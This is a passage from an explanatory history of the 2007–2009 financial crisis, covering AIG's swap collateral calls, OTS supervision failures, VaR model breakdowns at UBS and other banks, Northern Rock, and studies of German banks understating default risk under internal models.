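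AIGFP reran the model every month and tested what would happen if particular companies or industries got into trouble. The model was a serious attempt to measure default risk, and more cautious than the rating agencies' criteria. Like a value-at-risk model, it could underestimate losses if the bad years in its data were too mild.

AIG's ordinary risk systems were less useful. They showed zero market risk and zero credit exposure on all the super senior swaps because the chance of loss was "statistically infinitesimal". AIGFP had chosen the attachment points to make that chance tiny, so a system that measured only likely losses was bound to show zero.

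The model did not estimate the market value of the swaps or the debts from month to month, so it could not estimate how much cash AIGFP might have to hand over before any default occurred. In 2007, when trading in these pools dried up, AIG had to develop a separate valuation model. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), found that AIG's controls over the valuations were inadequate.

### Running out of cash without a default

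To protect buyers in case AIGFP could not pay, many of its contracts let them make collateral calls, which are demands for cash as security when the covered debt loses value. The buyer returned the cash if the debt recovered. Goldman Sachs, with $17.1 billion of swaps, could call for collateral once the debt had lost 4% of its value, while AIG's rating was in the AA range. The French bank Société Générale, with $18.6 billion, had a threshold of 8%. Some contracts had no threshold, and others had no collateral terms. A downgrade of AIG's credit rating could reduce or remove the thresholds.

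Suppose a seller covers $10 billion of super senior debt and has $1.5 billion in cash. It must hand over cash equal to any fall in the debt's value beyond 4%, or equal to the whole fall if its own credit rating drops to A.

| Stage | Value of the debt per $100 | Seller's rating | Total collateral due | Seller's remaining cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | AA | 0 | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | $94 | AA | $0.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
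| 3 | $85 | AA | $1.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 4 | $85 | A | $1.5 billion | 0 |
| 5 | $80 | A | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion short |

Every borrower in the pool keeps paying throughout. The debt loses value only because investors fear future defaults or need to sell. Between stages 3 and 4 the debt does not lose value, but the rating agencies downgrade the seller because it has handed over most of its cash, and the downgrade triggers a collateral call that takes the rest. A model of default losses would correctly show no loss at any stage, even though the seller goes bankrupt unless someone lends it money.

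AIG went through much the same sequence. When the first calls arrived in the summer of 2007, it argued that market prices were temporarily distorted and that its model gave a better guide. That became harder to maintain as the rating agencies downgraded the pools and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reported huge losses on similar ones. The following figures for 2008, from McDonald and Paulson, cover the swaps on multi-sector pools:

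| Date in 2008 | Collateral that buyers had demanded | Collateral that AIG had handed over | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, and collateral demands were $8.6 billion higher than on the previous Friday. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion the next day. AIGFP made its first payment for an actual default, of $15 million, in the last three months of 2008, after the rescue.

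### Were the losses real?

The head of AIGFP, Joseph Cassano, called the debts behind the swaps "money good", meaning they would pay in full whatever their market price in the meantime. In August 2007 he told investors he could not see a reasonable scenario in which AIGFP lost even one dollar on the swaps. If he was right, AIG was only short of cash, and Gorton's model was correct but incomplete.

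McDonald and Paulson tested the claim. After the rescue, the New York Fed lent most of the money that two companies, Maiden Lane II and Maiden Lane III, used to buy the troubled assets. Maiden Lane III bought most of the debts that the multi-sector swaps covered, for about 47% of face value. By October 2014, 59% of the securities in Maiden Lane III had suffered write-downs, which permanently reduce the amount investors will get back. The write-downs came to 12% of the securities' original value, and more could follow because about a third of the principal was still outstanding.

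The claim that the debts were "money good" was therefore false, and the model was wrong about defaults as well as leaving out cash needs. More than half of the deals suffered an event that the model had given a chance of about one in 700 for each deal. Even so, fear and forced selling probably pushed 2008 prices below what the debts were worth. The Maiden Lane III assets returned 35% in total before the company sold them, mostly in 2012, and the two companies together made a profit of $9.5 billion. But AIG lost $99 billion in 2008, more than the $96 billion of shareholders' equity it had at the start of the year, so McDonald and Paulson conclude that it was short of both cash and capital.

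### What the OTS saw and did

The OTS began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses in 2004. That year AIGFP paid an $80 million fine over a Justice Department complaint that an AIGFP subsidiary had aided securities fraud. In 2005 AIG reported about $2.5 billion of errors and weaknesses in its accounting for derivatives. The OTS's examination for that year, reported to AIG's board in March 2006, found weaknesses in AIGFP's stress testing, accounting policies, credit risk management and paperwork for complex deals. These criticisms were sensible but did not specifically concern the swaps. Joseph Gonzales, who then led the examinations, later told the FCIC that the OTS had not known about the swaps. AIG's annual report for 2006 gave their total as $483.6 billion but did not specify what kinds of debt they covered.

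According to Finn, after a review in early 2007 the OTS advised AIGFP to revisit its model's assumptions because the subprime market was getting worse. The written report of the review from 23 April to 13 July 2007 was milder. Its summary recommended better measurement of future credit exposure and better reporting of exceptions to credit limits, and said AIG could fix both in the normal course of business.

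The examiners knew that the swaps had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in a year, that AIG's main risk system did not capture their "potentially significant risks", and that mortgage-backed pools might do worse than their ratings implied. They nevertheless rated the swaps' risk as low, because the pools were diversified and AIGFP's appetite for risk was small. The review did not focus on funding and cash, which the collateral calls would later affect. The examiners also relied on AIGFP's estimate that its exposure to subprime pools was $25.2 billion. AIG later described $61 billion of its swaps as involving subprime mortgages, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of exposure.

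The Office of Thrift Supervision postponed examining subprime exposure more closely until 2008. The FCIC attributes the delay to limited time and staff. Goldman Sachs sent its first collateral demand about a week after the review.

Joseph St. Denis, a former SEC accountant with expertise in derivatives, was one of the people at AIGFP best able to question the valuations. He had joined in June 2006 to repair the accounting weaknesses, and his appointment helped persuade AIG's management to tell investors in early 2007 that the problem was solved. He resigned in September 2007 and later told Congress that Cassano had deliberately excluded him from valuing the swaps because he "would pollute the process". Lee had no dealings with St. Denis but thought that OTS examiners might have known of his situation.

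In February 2008 AIG disclosed a material weakness (a serious flaw in financial controls) in how it valued the swaps. It reported a fourth-quarter loss of more than $11 billion on them, but still forecast an eventual loss of between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion.

In an OTS letter dated 7 March, Lee (2008) told AIG's general counsel that AIGFP had been allowed to limit the access of key risk-control groups while doubts about the valuations were growing. The letter cut both AIG's overall rating and its risk management rating from 2 to 3, which signified "moderate deficiencies". It also required a correction plan within 30 days and monthly progress reports. Much of the evidence came from AIG's own filing and from discussions with PwC, so the OTS was largely following the auditor.

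AIG missed the deadline. Lee left in April to run the agency's Dallas region, and in July the OTS moved responsibility for AIG to Finn's office. In August OTS officials told the New York Fed they were "generally comfortable" with AIG's supply of cash. Analysts at the New York Fed disagreed, pointing to the collateral calls a downgrade would cause. The OTS began its in-depth review of the swaps in September, ten days before AIG asked the Fed for help, and finished it in October. Reich told the FCIC that even in September he had "no clue" how much AIG might owe on its swaps.

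Lee called the March letter "a first step on the enforcement ladder". Stronger measures included binding agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines. In June 2007 the OTS had imposed a formal agreement on AIG's savings bank over home loans that the bank had outsourced to an affiliate. It also made AIG reserve $128 million to help borrowers. In the same weeks, OTS examiners judged AIGFP's risk management adequate.

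### Why the OTS did not stop it

Finn blamed the law. Congress had asked the OTS to protect savings banks, and AIGFP had no dealings with AIG's savings bank. No agency regulated credit default swaps. European recognition gave the OTS no new powers, because American law still defined its authority. The OTS could restrict a parent company's activities if it had reasonable cause to see a serious risk to the savings bank, but that would have been hard to show for a swap book with no connection to the bank.

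The FCIC rejected this defence, pointing out that the OTS had sought the European role and had promised to supervise "AIG and its subsidiaries" through continuous on-site reviews. The OTS had also examined AIGFP, although Cassano reportedly thought the examiners were overreaching, and this undermines the claim that AIGFP was beyond its reach. Scott Polakoff, the acting director in 2009, conceded that the OTS should have directed AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005, which implies that he thought it could have.

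Finn is right that the European decision gave the OTS no extra power over AIGFP. But the decision also kept out European supervisors who might have had that power, so the OTS left AIGFP less supervised by accepting a role it lacked the means to perform than it would have by declining.

To issue a legal order, someone at the OTS would have had to think the swaps were dangerous, and nobody there seems to have thought so until 2008. Reich came to see the agency as "a gnat on an elephant" and said it had never fully understood AIGFP. Lee said his team had regarded the swaps as "fairly benign", partly because they sold for a low premium and the debts had high ratings. But a low premium showed only that AIGFP and its customers thought the risk was small, and the OTS was supposed to be checking AIGFP's view.

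The strongest objection to blaming a lack of skill is that better-equipped people made the same mistake. AIG's management, the rating agencies, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch all trusted super senior debt, and the Congressional Oversight Panel thought it unlikely that a better regulatory structure would have prevented the build-up. The objection is fair for default risk, because the mortgage losses of 2008 were hard to predict.

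The collateral calls were easier to foresee. According to ProPublica, the OTS had sampled some of the contracts and knew they had collateral terms. If the $78 billion of multi-sector debt lost 20% of its value and every contract required full collateral, AIGFP would owe $15.6 billion in cash. An examiner could have calculated this and asked where the money would come from without Gorton's model or any view on whether borrowers would default. The parent company had about $9 billion of cash in the second week of September 2008. Lee said afterwards that "we missed the impact" of the collateral terms, and that AIG's $75 billion of highly rated assets had reassured his office. But most of AIG's wealth was in insurance companies whose regulators restricted transfers to the rest of the group.

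Peirce argues in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* that accounts of the collapse have neglected the troubles of AIG's insurance companies. AIG's life insurers lent bonds to banks and brokers in return for cash, which AIG had to give back when the borrowers returned the bonds. Lenders normally keep such cash in safe, short-term investments. From late 2005 AIG put much of it into mortgage securities, just as AIGFP was deciding to avoid subprime loans. At the end of 2007, 65% of the cash was in assets sensitive to house prices and defaults, while other lenders averaged 33% in comparable categories.

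Between 12 and 30 September 2008, the borrowers demanded about $24 billion of their cash back. AIG could not raise it by selling the mortgage securities, which had cost about $40 billion and were worth $23.5 billion at the end of the month. Losses on the programme reached about $21 billion in 2008. McDonald and Paulson calculate that, without the capital that the rescue made possible, eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurers would have ended the year with negative capital.

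State insurance regulators, who supervised the life insurers, also share the blame. New York's regulators noticed the mortgage purchases in mid-2006 but did not object, because the securities had AAA ratings and were easy to sell. Texas's regulators found them in mid-2007 and, with other states, pressed AIG to shrink the securities-lending programme, which fell from $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008. The state regulators say that they could have wound it down in an orderly way if AIGFP's troubles had not frightened the borrowers, and that the group had enough assets to keep the insurers solvent. The Panel replied that this assumes AIG's parent company did not need the same assets for AIGFP. The two problems made each other worse, so it is not possible to say how either would have ended alone.

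Peirce's argument is a weak defence of the OTS. State regulators had no authority over AIGFP, and the OTS relied on them to supervise the insurers, so only a consolidated supervisor could add up the two bets on housing. In November 2007 the Texas regulators described the securities lending problem, including about $1 billion of losses so far, at a meeting the OTS had convened, and raised it again with OTS staff in private. The OTS did not follow up with them. Lee did observe in the letter four months later that two AIG units had cut their subprime exposure while two others had increased theirs, and criticised AIG for having no way to share the information.

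## 2007 to 2009: what the losses showed about the models and the supervisors

No capital rule covered AIG's default swaps. The big banks held similar debts in trading portfolios that were subject to capital rules, and the requirements came largely from value-at-risk (VaR) models that supervisors had approved. The summer of 2007 was the hardest test of those models since the Basel Committee accepted them in 1996.

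### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

A correct 99% VaR should produce two or three exceptions a year, so most quarters should have one or none. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) reports that large firms had between two and sixteen exceptions in the third quarter of 2007 alone. Under the 1996 rules, ten exceptions in a whole year put a bank in the red zone. For the report, seven agencies from five countries questioned eleven of the largest banks and securities firms.

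O'Brien and Szerszen followed five large American banks, which they did not name, from June 2007 through the crisis:

| Banks | Days on which the loss exceeded VaR | Exceptions per 250 days | Average VaR as a share of the loss the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 1% | 2 or 3 | 100% |
| Three better performers | 2.7% to 4% | 7 to 10 | 40% to 70% |
| Fourth bank | 5% | 12 or 13 | 30% or less |
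| Fifth bank | 10% | 25 | 30% or less |

The banks' VaRs rose, and at the three better performers the average more than doubled, but the increase took months, while daily results had become far more volatile almost at once. Part of the delay came from the length of the price histories used to calculate VaR. Most of the five banks used historical simulation, and their histories went back about three years on average. Suppose a window holds 750 days, so that the 99% VaR is roughly the eighth-worst loss, and markets then become so volatile that all the worst days are recent. After 60 volatile days, eight of the 60 losses are at least as large as the VaR, so the bank should expect an exception on about one day in eight. After 250 volatile days, the rate is still about one in thirty. The banks also updated their price data with an average lag of about a month.

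O'Brien and Szerszeń also tested a simple model that uses only a bank's past daily results, like the one Berkowitz and O'Brien had tested on the 1998 turmoil. During the crisis it also had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions did not cluster. It also overreacted to single large losses. O'Brien and Szerszeń's *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017) found that the banks' own VaRs were too high again after the crisis.

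Firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that updating their models with newer prices raised VaR by from 10% to at least 200%, and mostly by 30% to 80%. Yet most of them also said that VaR had generally worked as expected. They meant that a measure based on past prices cannot account for a shock larger than any in its history. That is a reasonable view for a risk manager, but it does little to justify using VaR to set the capital banks held against such shocks.

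### Twenty-five standard deviations

The best-known description of the models' failure came in August 2007, when David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was explaining losses at hedge funds that Goldman managed, one of which had lost about 30% of its value in a week, rather than discussing the bank's official VaR. But the funds' models and the banks' models shared the assumption that past price movements show how large future ones can be.

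The standard deviation measures how widely daily results vary. If the results follow a bell curve, a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations occurs on 1% of days, and some banks used this relationship to calculate a 99% VaR. Under the same assumption, a loss of 25 or more standard deviations has a daily probability of about 3 × 10^−138, so it should occur about once every 10^135 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

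Viniar's remark is evidence that the model was wrong, not that the bank was unlucky. Even someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the model in July 2007 should have abandoned it after one such day, because the loss would have been vastly more likely under almost any other model. For example, if the true standard deviation was ten times the assumed one, the loss was 2.5 standard deviations, and a loss at least that large happens about once in 160 trading days. Several such days in a row also contradict the assumption that each day's result is independent of the last.

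Adair Turner, who became chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) in September 2008, wrote in the *Turner Review* (2009), his report to the government on the crisis, that prices had often moved by amounts that were almost impossible according to the models. He blamed short price histories, the assumption that price changes follow a bell curve, and the assumption that one firm's trades do not affect the market or coincide with everyone else's. Measured by VaR, risk was low in the spring of 2007, when the danger to the whole system was very high.

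Turner also doubted that longer histories of data would fully solve the problem. In physics, a random sample can reveal the properties of a fixed population, but markets may have no fixed population to sample because people change what they do. If so, nobody can calculate the chance of an extreme loss, however much data they have.

### UBS and the positions with no measured risk

The worst error of the risk model at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, was that it showed almost no risk. UBS wrote down $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, ordered it to investigate itself. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, UBS's lawyers and internal auditors did so with outside help. The bank published a summary for shareholders in April 2008. The commission then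 made its own inquiries, and its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's account.

UBS's investment bank packaged mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold layers of them to investors. The super senior layer was hard to sell because it paid so little interest, so the CDO desk kept it. UBS's AA+ rating let it borrow cheaply, and it charged every desk the same low rate regardless of what the desk bought. If a super senior holding paid 0.2 percentage points more than it cost to fund, $1 billion of it would earn only $2 million a year, so the trade was worthwhile only on a huge scale. By the summer of 2007 UBS held about $50 billion, which would earn $100 million a year at that margin.

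The bank's risk limits did not prevent this. Its risk measures relied heavily on the holdings' AAA ratings, and AAA debt prices had historically been very stable. The Senior Supervisors Group found that firms with heavy losses tended to use the price history of AAA company bonds as a stand-in for that of super senior CDOs, which had hardly any history of their own. But the two lose value differently. A super senior layer can fall in value very fast once losses on the pool have wiped out the layers below it.

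The desk also bought protection against losses. UBS then treated the position as "VaR neutral" and left it out of key risk reports. Some of these hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. On a $1 billion holding, a 4% hedge would pay at most $40 million. If the debt fell by 30%, the bank would lose $260 million on a position its senior managers could not see. Other hedges came from specialist bond insurers, and UBS did not account for these insurers being more likely to fail if the CDOs they insured lost value.

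UBS wrote down its super senior holdings by $21.7 billion, the largest single source of its losses. The bank's model had wrongly put the risk of these positions close to zero, so the capital rule required little capital against them. The Basel Committee's multiplier of three, the main protection against model error, made little difference because tripling a figure close to zero still gives a small number.

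A crude limit on the size of holdings would have worked better. UBS managers had discussed capping the balance sheet since 2005, but in March 2007 a risk committee declined to introduce hard limits for the time being. Most business lines also had no limit on the face value of their holdings. The Senior Supervisors Group found that firms that avoided large unexpected losses used many risk measures at once, sometimes including face values. Some had identified the main risks by mid-2006. Others sold part of a holding to find out what it was worth.

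UBS had stress-tested its positions, but its staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Its research analysts were publishing doubts about the quality of subprime loans while its mortgage desks were asking for higher risk limits, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. Even the analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses. Internal auditors had warned a senior risk committee that such securities could deteriorate suddenly, and the committee ordered a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

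The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly gambled for bonuses or that risk controllers had looked away. Both groups had believed their figures, which makes the case harder for supervisors than a fraud would be. Basel II's use test would not have caught the problem, because UBS relied on its own figures to run the business. In early 2008 the bank took its American mortgage positions out of its daily VaR. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was not "an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions". In October 2008 the Swiss government put 6 billion francs of capital into UBS, and the central bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of its troubled assets.

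### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a Newcastle mortgage lender, had grown much faster than its deposits. It relied on other financial institutions for loans and to buy its securitised mortgages. Hyun Song Shin, a Princeton economist, calculated in *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009) that ordinary savers supplied only 23% of its funding by the summer of 2007, and that its assets were 58 times its common equity.

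On 29 June 2007 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) approved Northern Rock's internal ratings-based (IRB) model. The bank's own estimates of default and loss replaced the flat 50% risk weight on its mortgages, and its risk-weighted assets fell by about 44%. On 25 July the bank told investors to expect surplus capital for several years and raised its interim dividend by 30%.

The markets that Northern Rock depended on for funding seized up on 9 August 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan. Customers queued outside its branches for days, in the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century, until the government guaranteed their deposits on 17 September. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

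Raising the dividend from 10.9p to 14.2p a share cost about £14 million, which was little for a bank with more than £110 billion of assets, despite the timing. The increase is more useful as evidence of how the bank understood the approval. Six weeks before the bank's funding disappeared, its supervisor had accepted a calculation showing that it had capital to spare.

Even a correct calculation could have failed to protect the bank. Turner attributed the failure to the loss of funding, since no serious credit problems were visible at the time. An IRB model estimates how many borrowers will default, not how many of the bank's own lenders will refuse to renew their loans, and the Basel II formulas required no capital for that risk.

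The bank's records were also less sound than they looked. In 2010 the FSA fined and banned a former deputy chief executive over mortgage arrears figures, published in early 2007, that had left out 1,917 loans. Five months after the bank published those figures, the FSA approved the bank's estimates of default rates, which depend on accurate arrears data.

### What the supervisors said about themselves

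The first official review, published by the Senior Supervisors Group on 6 March 2008, dealt mainly with the firms. It reported that the eleven firms it covered had entered the turmoil with capital generally well above requirements, and that all of them had obtained enough funding in 2007. The supervisors promised tougher capital standards and better guidance. Eight days later Bear Stearns, which also met its capital requirement, needed emergency money from the Federal Reserve. In September the Swiss regulator was more direct, conceding that supervisors too had failed to recognise the risks in time.

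The FSA asked its internal auditors to examine how it had supervised Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, a review panel had judged in early 2006 that the bank merited the lightest supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) lists the auditors' main criticisms: the supervisory team had not pressed the bank's managers about how changing markets threatened its business model, line managers had not checked the team's work, and too few people were assigned to the bank. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that key meetings were not recorded.

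Langton (2008) reported in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that its supervision of Northern Rock had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome. His doubt was reasonable, since a supervisor who visited more often in 2006 might have accepted the same business model. The FSA's board treated the problem as poor execution. In a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*, it reaffirmed its "principles-based" approach and repeated that firms' boards and managements bore the primary responsibility.

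A year later, Turner blamed that approach in the *Turner Review*. He wrote that the FSA had believed markets would mostly correct themselves and that a firm's managers could judge its risks better than a regulator could. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had proper systems and procedures, and seldom challenged its strategy. When the FSA vetted candidates for senior risk jobs, it looked for past misconduct, not technical skill. Much of the attention it did give to banks' soundness went into negotiating and introducing Basel II.

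Approving a bank's internal risk model takes many hours of scarce expert time, and the agency that approved Northern Rock's model had too few people supervising the bank itself. Approving even an accurate model could do harm if the review kept supervisors from examining where the bank would find money in a bad month.

Turner thought the failure to watch the whole system was far more important to the origins of the crisis than any failure to supervise a particular bank. The Bank of England concentrated on inflation and the FSA on individual firms, and neither monitored the risks that firms shared. He later said in Prospect's *Adair Turner the interview* that "the global regulatory system in total failed" and that the FSA had been readier than any other institution to admit its mistakes.

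In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed had missed the trouble at the banks it supervised. Beim had unlimited access on condition that his results stayed secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), which appeared after the report had become public. He interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the greatest obstacle was the institution's culture, which avoided risk and deferred to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, who often pressed them into a consensus that weakened their findings.

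Junior staff interviewed after a disaster have reason to say that they would have spoken up if their bosses had let them. But their account fits what happened at the SEC, where staff noticed most of Bear Stearns's weaknesses and did not force the firm to fix them. The New York Fed had more power over banks than the SEC had over Bear, and its examiners had ready access to the banks' information. If Beim was right, a supervisor can have the data, skill and legal authority it needs and still fail because its staff learn not to disagree. He urged the New York Fed to hire expert examiners and encourage them to speak up.

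### Which ratio gave the better warning?

Two studies found that leverage ratios predicted trouble better than risk-weighted ratios did. Risk-weighted ratios depended on the models and the official weights, while leverage ratios left out both. If the weights had been good, the risk-weighted ratio should have been the better predictor, because it combines how much a bank has borrowed with how risky its assets are.

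In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros tested whether the capital ratios of about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 predicted which banks later failed. The leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure, but the risk-weighted ratio was not.

*Bank Capital: Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (2010), by Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Ouarda Merrouche, compared banks' capital with their later share returns in several countries. Before the crisis, capital made no difference to returns. During the crisis, shares in better-capitalised banks did better, especially among the largest banks, and the link was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-weighted ratio.

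The likely explanation is that the weights were not merely imprecise but wrong in a particular direction. Take two banks with $100 of assets each:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $2 | $5 |
| Risk-weighted assets | $20 | $60 |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 10% | 8.3% |
| Leverage ratio | 2% | 5% |
| Capital after losing 3% of assets | −$1 | $2 |

One bank may look safer than another by the official risk-weighted ratio only because its assets have low risk weights. If those assets are AAA mortgage securities, the low weights are the mistake, and the banks that held the most of these securities could also borrow the most. Random errors in the weights would have made the ratio's predictions less precise. An error that let the most exposed banks operate with the least capital could make those predictions even less reliable.

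Both studies cover only one crisis, in which supposedly safe assets did unusual harm, so a leverage ratio was bound to look good. An earlier study of American bank failures around 1990, *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (2000) by Arturo Estrella, Sangkyun Park and Stavros Peristiani, found that simple ratios predicted failure about as well as risk-weighted ones over a year or two, but that risk-weighted ratios did better further ahead. The risk weights then were the fixed ones of 1988, and banks had not had long to work around them. Leverage ratios also depend on accounting rules, and American rules let banks report smaller balance sheets than European rules did for the same derivatives.

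### How far were the models to blame?

The case against the models is strongest in trading. The Senior Supervisors Group traced most of large firms' trading losses in late 2007 to super senior CDOs backed by subprime mortgages. UBS held its super senior CDOs in its trading portfolio, where VaR set much of the capital requirement. Turner argued that very low capital requirements for trading had played a major role in the lead-up to the crisis, and reported that changes the Basel Committee had already adopted would more than triple the requirement at some banks. VaR was originally used for assets such as government bonds and major currencies, which a bank can sell within days. Banks then filled their trading portfolios with complex credit products, partly because the same assets would have required more capital as ordinary loans.

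Basel II was barely in force when the losses began. This is a fair defense of its models for loans, but not of the VaR models, which had been setting capital requirements for about a decade. Turner thought Basel II might have helped if it had arrived ten years earlier, because it would have made banks hold more capital for mortgages with small down payments than for safe ones.

A better defence of VaR is that the rating agencies misjudged the risk first. A bank without a model would have used the Basel Committee's standard method for trading assets, which also relied on ratings and required at most $1.60 of capital per $100 for the issuer-specific risk of a highly rated security. UBS wrote off more than $40 per $100 of its super senior holdings, so the standard method would not have protected it. But the model's treatment of hedges also removed the positions from UBS's own reports, so senior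 managers did not know how much the bank held.

Other losses involved no models. Banks had set up off-balance-sheet vehicles that bought long-term securities with short-term borrowing, and had promised to lend to these vehicles if investors withdrew. Under the 1988 Accord, banks needed no capital for promises lasting a year or less. When investors withdrew in 2007, banks had to provide the money or take back the assets. Some banks, fearing for their reputations, also rescued vehicles they had no legal duty to support. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail, was still under the 1988 Accord and held mostly mortgages. Turner also pointed to crises in the 1930s, 1980s and 1990s that came almost entirely from ordinary lending, for which supervisors did not accept banks' own models until Basel II.

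Then there are the runs. A firm that borrows against securities gets less cash than they are worth, and the gap, called a haircut, protects the lender. The *Turner Review* includes International Monetary Fund figures for typical haircuts before and during the crisis:

| Collateral | April 2007 | August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bonds | 0.25% | 3% |
| Securities backed by prime mortgages | 2% to 4% | 10% to 20% |
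| Other asset-backed securities | 3% to 5% | 50% to 60% |
| AAA layers of CDOs | 2% to 4% | 95% in theory; lenders no longer accepted them |

A firm with $50 billion of asset-backed securities could borrow at least $47.5 billion against them in April 2007. Sixteen months later it could borrow at most $25 billion. A firm that had borrowed $47.5 billion then had to find at least $22.5 billion elsewhere, even if every borrower whose loan backed the securities was paying on time. No plausible capital requirement would have covered that gap. The rules could have limited firms' short-term borrowing, but neither Basel accord did.

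The capital rules were partly to blame even for failures caused by runs. Lenders could not tell which firms held the bad securities, but they knew that a firm with leverage of 30 to 1 could not absorb large losses, so they had reason to abandon it. More capital would probably have slowed some of the runs, though it might not have saved a bank funded like Northern Rock.

Banks could have lent recklessly on houses and relied on lenders who might pull out quickly without approved models, so a crisis of some kind would probably have come anyway. The models had more influence on where the losses fell and who noticed them. They let some of the largest banks keep the riskiest part of the mortgage business on their own books with little capital, and they gave supervisors a respectable reason not to object. Turner wrote that mathematical sophistication had provided "false assurance" that plainer signs,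 such as rapid lending and growing balance sheets, did not matter. UBS's managers needed no model to see the rapid growth of their balance sheet, which they had been discussing since 2005.

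## 2009 to 2022: studies of whether banks understated their risk

According to the Swiss regulator, UBS's managers and risk controllers believed their own misleading figures. After the crisis, economists tried to find out whether such honest mistakes were typical. When a bank's own risk estimates determine its required capital, the bank saves money whenever those estimates are too low. If banks mostly underestimated their risk, and did so most when they most needed the savings, better statistics alone would not solve the problem.

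### Telling a convenient error from an honest one

Suppose two banks lend to the same manufacturer, and one reports a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% while the other reports 1%. Loan contracts usually treat a default on one of a firm's loans as a default on all of them, so the firm has only one PD and at least one bank is wrong. Whether the firm defaults won't show which, because default is possible but unlikely at either PD.

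With data on thousands of loans, a researcher can compare the average estimated probability of default with the share of borrowers who defaulted. But a recession will make even careful estimates look too low. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year avoids this problem, because both banks face the same recession. However, this comparison shows only that the banks disagree.

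Neither comparison shows whether banks understated risk on purpose. To investigate this, researchers looked at where the low estimates occurred. Honest mistakes should be about as common at banks with plenty of capital as at banks running short, and about as common on loans whose PD affects required capital as on loans whose PD does not.

### German loans under two sets of rules

German supervisors required banks to move their loans to the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. Each portfolio moved when supervisors approved its model. Meanwhile, banks also reported probabilities of default (PDs) for the loans still waiting, but those PDs did not affect their capital requirements. Each bank was therefore estimating PDs for two groups of loans, and a low estimate reduced its required capital for only one of them.

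Behn, Haselmann and Vig's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021) used this arrangement to test banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD). The data came from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which records every corporate loan of at least €1.5 million. The paper compared PDs with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012 at the 45 German banks that had adopted the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach.

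| | Loans whose PD set the bank's capital | Loans still waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For loans where a low estimated probability of default reduced the capital a bank had to hold, defaults exceeded the banks' estimates every year, including during the recovery after 2009. For the other loans, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

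The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had a loan of each kind from different banks. For the same firm in the same year, the estimated probability of default (PD) was 22% to 29% lower when it was used to set capital requirements. For the median loan, correcting a gap of that size would raise required capital from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 per €100 of unsecured lending.

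The understatement was far larger for the borrowers that looked safest. Behn and colleagues sorted about 238,000 IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD:

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, using reported PDs | Capital per €100 unsecured, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
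| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Under the Basel II formula, understating the probability of default (PD) by a given amount reduces required capital most for the safest-looking loans, because required capital rises steeply with PD at the bottom of the scale and more slowly further up. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans studied, an increase of 76%. The safest-looking group accounted for €24.4 billion of that.

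### Did the banks know?

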